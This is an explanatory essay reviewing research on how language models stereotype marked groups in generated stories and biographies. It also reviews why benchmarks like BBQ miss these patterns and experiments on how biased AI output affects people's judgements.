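*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) collected about 650,000 stories from 23 language models, including recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Each prompt gave the main character one attribute, such as a religion or an income level, and a situation, such as going to a job interview, and left the model to invent everything else. Native speakers translated the prompts into ten languages, including English, French, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese.

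Three language models then read each story and recorded 19 facts about the character, including age, education and profession. The researchers looked for combinations that were unusually common:

lift = share of characters with trait B among those given attribute A ÷ share with trait B among all characters

Suppose 4 per cent of all characters work in finance, but 12 per cent of the Jewish ones do. The lift is 12 ÷ 4 = 3. The other 88 per cent of Jewish characters would not work in finance, so a reader of a few stories might not notice the pattern. The researchers kept the 1,580 combinations that were statistically significant and had a lift of at least 2.

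To decide which combinations were harmful, the researchers recruited 247 people in the UK. Each rated 50 combinations on a five-point scale for whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, and about eight people rated each one. A combination counted as harmful if its median rating was 4 or 5. The raters also judged whether it was common in real life, but a combination could count as harmful whether or not it was. These are some of the harmful ones:

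| Attribute in the prompt | Trait the models added | Models that did this, out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Non-binary | Works in the arts or creative industries | 23 |
| Jewish | Works in finance | 12 |
| High income | Jewish | 10 |
| Woman | Has an administrative job | 3 |

Each model produced between 20 (MiniMax M2.5) and 45 (Gemini 3 Flash) harmful combinations, along with about 200 harmless ones. A quarter of the harmful combinations appeared in at least half of the models. Larger models did no better than smaller ones, and models with higher overall user ratings tended to produce slightly more harmful combinations. Since the models came from ten companies, the most likely causes are similar training text and tuning methods.

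Telling a model to avoid stereotypes reduced the number of harmful combinations, but asking it for diverse and inclusive characters did not. Asking for diversity may make a character's identity more prominent without changing what the model associates with that identity.

The calculation detects marked traits better than unmarked defaults. If 60 per cent of all characters are White, the highest possible lift for being White is 100 ÷ 60 = 1.67, which is below the cut-off, so this part of the test wouldn't detect a model that made nearly every doctor White.

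### Different stereotypes in different languages

About half of the harmful results for each model appeared in only one or two of the ten languages. In English, Latin American immigrant characters often had little education. Rural characters were illiterate almost only in languages that the models connected with developing countries. A few combinations, such as poor people being disabled, appeared in all ten languages.

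Some of this variety may be due to small samples, since each model wrote only 36 stories per attribute in each language, one for every situation. A moderate association could exist in all ten languages but pass the statistical test in only two. But small samples wouldn't explain why the results for French, Italian and Dutch resembled one another, or why models generally produced more harmful combinations about groups that are minorities where the language is spoken.

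Christians were an exception, because models produced more harmful combinations about them in languages whose speakers are mostly Christian than in Arabic, Chinese and Hindi. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that in English, the label "Christian" led models to write about working-class Latin American immigrants and so to use stereotypes about those immigrants. Reporting bias could contribute to this association, since English-language writers have little reason to mention that an ordinary office worker is Christian.

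The UK raters, 90 per cent of whom were White, probably missed some stereotypes that people elsewhere would recognise. They also rated bare combinations rather than stories, so they couldn't judge whether a particular story treated its character with respect. The test counts a Jewish character's job as a banker even if the story gives that character a complicated and sympathetic life.

### Competent but cold

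*AI regurgitates antisemitic tropes reflecting human bias, study finds* (Jeffay, 2026) describes a study of ChatGPT's character portraits by two Israeli psychologists, Gal Gutman and Michael Gilead. They had ChatGPT list 126 typically Jewish names, such as Ethan Katz, and 126 non-Jewish ones, such as Tyler Johnson, and then write a 100-word biography for each, with good and bad traits, a home and an occupation. The researchers removed the names and all references to religion from the biographies, then had a different model rate the characters.

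The model rated the Jewish characters as more competent, privileged, dominant and self-controlled, but also as less warm, friendly and likeable. Tests with people in the United States gave similar results. In the stereotype content model, high competence and low warmth together evoke envy, so praising a group's competence could still set it apart.

The researchers also had AI match the two sets of traits to fictional characters. The Jewish profile produced Sherlock Holmes, Hannibal Lecter and Michael Corleone, and the other profile produced Charlie Brown, Marge Simpson and Bilbo Baggins. The lists make the contrast vivid, but a small difference in competence and warmth might be enough to produce them, because fiction has many clever villains and kind, ordinary heroes.

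A more serious problem is that Tyler, Kyle and Dylan, the non-Jewish first names that Jeffay mentions, may suggest a different age or social class from Ethan, Noah and Gabriel. Class could then explain some of the difference in competence. Occupation could matter too, because people may see a surgeon as more competent and less warm than a teacher, whatever their religion. If the model more often gave Jewish characters jobs like surgeon, that would still be a stereotype, but a simpler one than a belief that Jews are cold.

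The study compared many characters using the same procedure. It tested ChatGPT-4 Turbo, DeepSeek and Mistral, at least one of which was already old when the results appeared. *StereoTales* found that newer models linked Jews with money and finance, which suggests that part of the pattern has lasted.

### Twelve South African names

McKenna and Tshuma (2026), in *Insidious by Design*, used names to examine how chatbots write about South Africans. They gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, trying 12 names in each. In one opening the character gets out of bed, and in the other they collect a school-leaving certificate. When the character was named Nompilo Tshuma, a Ndebele or Zulu woman's name, the story was about a poor area, a family's sacrifices and hope for something better. When the character was named Schalk, an Afrikaner man's name, he had a plan, a bursary and an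 engineering society to join.

McKenna and Tshuma conclude that Black characters face hardship while White characters act on their plans, and that women have rich inner lives while men get things done. The stories about Black characters are sympathetic, which may make the pattern harder to notice. They resemble GPT-3.5's many stories about African Americans facing hardship, though the South African prompts never mentioned race.

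This study is much weaker evidence than *StereoTales*, and its authors call it small-scale and exploratory. It has 96 stories, one for each combination of name, opening and chatbot, and any single story could easily have come out differently if generated again. The authors interpreted the stories themselves, knowing which names had produced them. Two of the names are their own, so a chatbot could have used anything it had learned about either academic in the story.

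Some difference in the characters' circumstances would be realistic, since Black South Africans are more likely than White ones to be poor. It's harder to justify giving one character an engineering society and another only her family's hopes, because many poor students also have plans. A larger test could keep the character's income the same in every prompt and check whether the plans still depended on the name.

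### What developers' bias tests miss

When developers release a new model, they usually publish a system card describing its abilities, risks and test results. Le Jeune and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6, in which the model scored 99.7 per cent on BBQ, a widely used test of bias in answering questions. A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something bad or had trouble with something. For example, an old man and a young man were trying to book a taxi with an app, and the model is asked who found it difficult. The text doesn't include the answer, so the model should reply that it can't tell. Other versions supply the missing information, and the model has to use it.

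BBQ is a reasonable test of whether a model jumps to a conclusion about somebody. It can't detect othering in flattering language, because the model only chooses an answer and never describes anyone. A model could score 100 per cent and still describe every Black woman as resilient. Le Jeune and colleagues note that the best models get nearly perfect scores on BBQ, yet all 23 models in their own test produced harmful combinations.

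*StereoTales* can detect some flattering stereotypes, such as giving non-binary people creative jobs. But it records facts about a character, such as education and income, so it would miss the stereotype of the resilient Black woman. Detecting that stereotype requires comparing the words a model uses for different groups, as Cheng and colleagues did in *Marked Personas*.

People can't read 650,000 stories, so developers might want a model to check them. Le Jeune and colleagues tested this approach by having the 23 models rate the same combinations that the UK raters had rated. The ratings agreed moderately well (a rank correlation of 0.62, where 1 would be perfect agreement). On average, models rated stereotypes about religion, immigration, education and income as less harmful than people did, and those about gender as slightly more harmful.

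These differences were at most about a third of a point on the five-point scale. However, education, employment and income were also among the subjects on which the models produced the most harmful combinations, so an automatic check would be least strict on the subjects where developers most need it.

### Whether people follow biased advice

Audits describe what people might read, but finding out how it affects them takes separate experiments. The closest match to the Google case is an experiment by Hammaad Adam and colleagues (2022), *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*. In it, 438 clinicians and 516 other people read summaries of invented crisis hotline calls about a man with a mental health emergency, then decided whether to send medical help or call the police.

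Without advice, participants made similar decisions regardless of the man's race or religion, with no clear difference between groups. Some participants then got recommendations from a language model that the researchers had deliberately biased to suggest calling the police more often for Black or Muslim men. Those participants also chose to call the police more often for these men, and clinicians were as easily influenced as everyone else. When the same model only flagged a risk of violence and didn't recommend an action, participants' decisions stayed unbiased.

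The experiment is good evidence that biased advice can change how people treat members of a group. It also suggests that wording matters, which is relevant because the Google overviews about Africans and Algerians contained instructions, such as to call the emergency services. But participants in the experiment had to make a decision with little other information, whereas many people who saw the Google overviews were testing the search engine and were not actually alone with anyone.

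Models can also affect judgements without giving advice. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot had people judge whether a set of faces looked more happy or more sad on average. The participants chose "sad" slightly too often, about 53 per cent of the time. A program trained on their answers chose it about 65 per cent of the time. New participants who worked with this program became more likely to choose "sad".

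Another of their experiments is closer to othering. Participants saw pictures of financial managers from the image generator Stable Diffusion, most of which showed White men. Afterwards they were more likely to pick a White man when asked who in a set of photographs was a financial manager. Women and Black people were mostly missing from the pictures rather than portrayed negatively. The experiment measured guesses about a job, though, and someone who guesses this way won't necessarily reject a Black applicant.

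Writing with a model can also affect people's opinions. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Its suggestions affected both what they wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards. People often connect their opinions about immigrants or Muslims with their own group, so those opinions may be harder to change than opinions about social media.

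None of these experiments used the friendly, slightly repetitive text that chatbots most often write about marked groups. The experiments with animal slurs measured how a description affects readers' willingness to harm a group, but those descriptions were openly hostile. Gutman and Gilead's study came closer, since its participants formed impressions of characters from a model's ordinary biographies. But the biographies no longer mentioned that anyone was Jewish, so readers had no reason to change their opinion of Jews.

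### Variety and prejudice

Research on prejudice offers an indirect reason to expect an effect. In *Modifying perceived variability* (2013), Abdelatif Er-rafiy and Markus Brauer tested whether people become less prejudiced when they see more variety in a group. Their experiments in France used posters that presented Arabs as individuals with different characters. People who had seen the posters showed less prejudice and discriminated less. The posters didn't need to claim that Arabs were especially nice to have this effect.

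If portraying a group as more varied reduces prejudice, stories that make its members seem alike might plausibly sustain or increase it, but this doesn't follow directly. The posters' message was explicit, whereas homogeneity bias is spread over thousands of texts, and any one reader sees only a few. In the first large study of that bias, two stories about African Americans were more alike than two about White Americans only 59% of the time. A person would have to read many stories to notice this difference, but might absorb it without noticing.

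Researchers could test this by giving one group of readers 20 repetitive stories about migrant bus drivers and another group 20 varied ones, all equally friendly. If the first group then gave less help to a migrant who needed it, the sameness of the stories would be the likely cause.

### What the people described notice

Vinitha Gadiraju and colleagues (2023) held 19 focus groups in which 56 people with disabilities asked a chatbot about disability and discussed its answers. The title of their paper, *"I wouldn't say offensive but…"*, quotes a participant. Participants rarely found the answers openly offensive, but they recognised stereotypes from their own lives and from the media. Some answers portrayed disabled people as existing to inspire others, and some showed a person without a disability coming to the rescue.

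An abuse filter would let such answers through, and raters without disabilities might even like them. The focus groups are therefore good evidence that people can find even polite text about them othering. They can't show how common these answers were, because participants chose their own questions and the chatbot is now several years old.

They also don't show how other readers respond. Someone who reads about an inspiring wheelchair user may become more willing to help, or may admire her but leave her out of decisions about her own life. The second response would be a mild form of what Opotow called moral exclusion. To find out how readers respond, researchers would need to give them such a story and ask, for example, who should decide where she lives.
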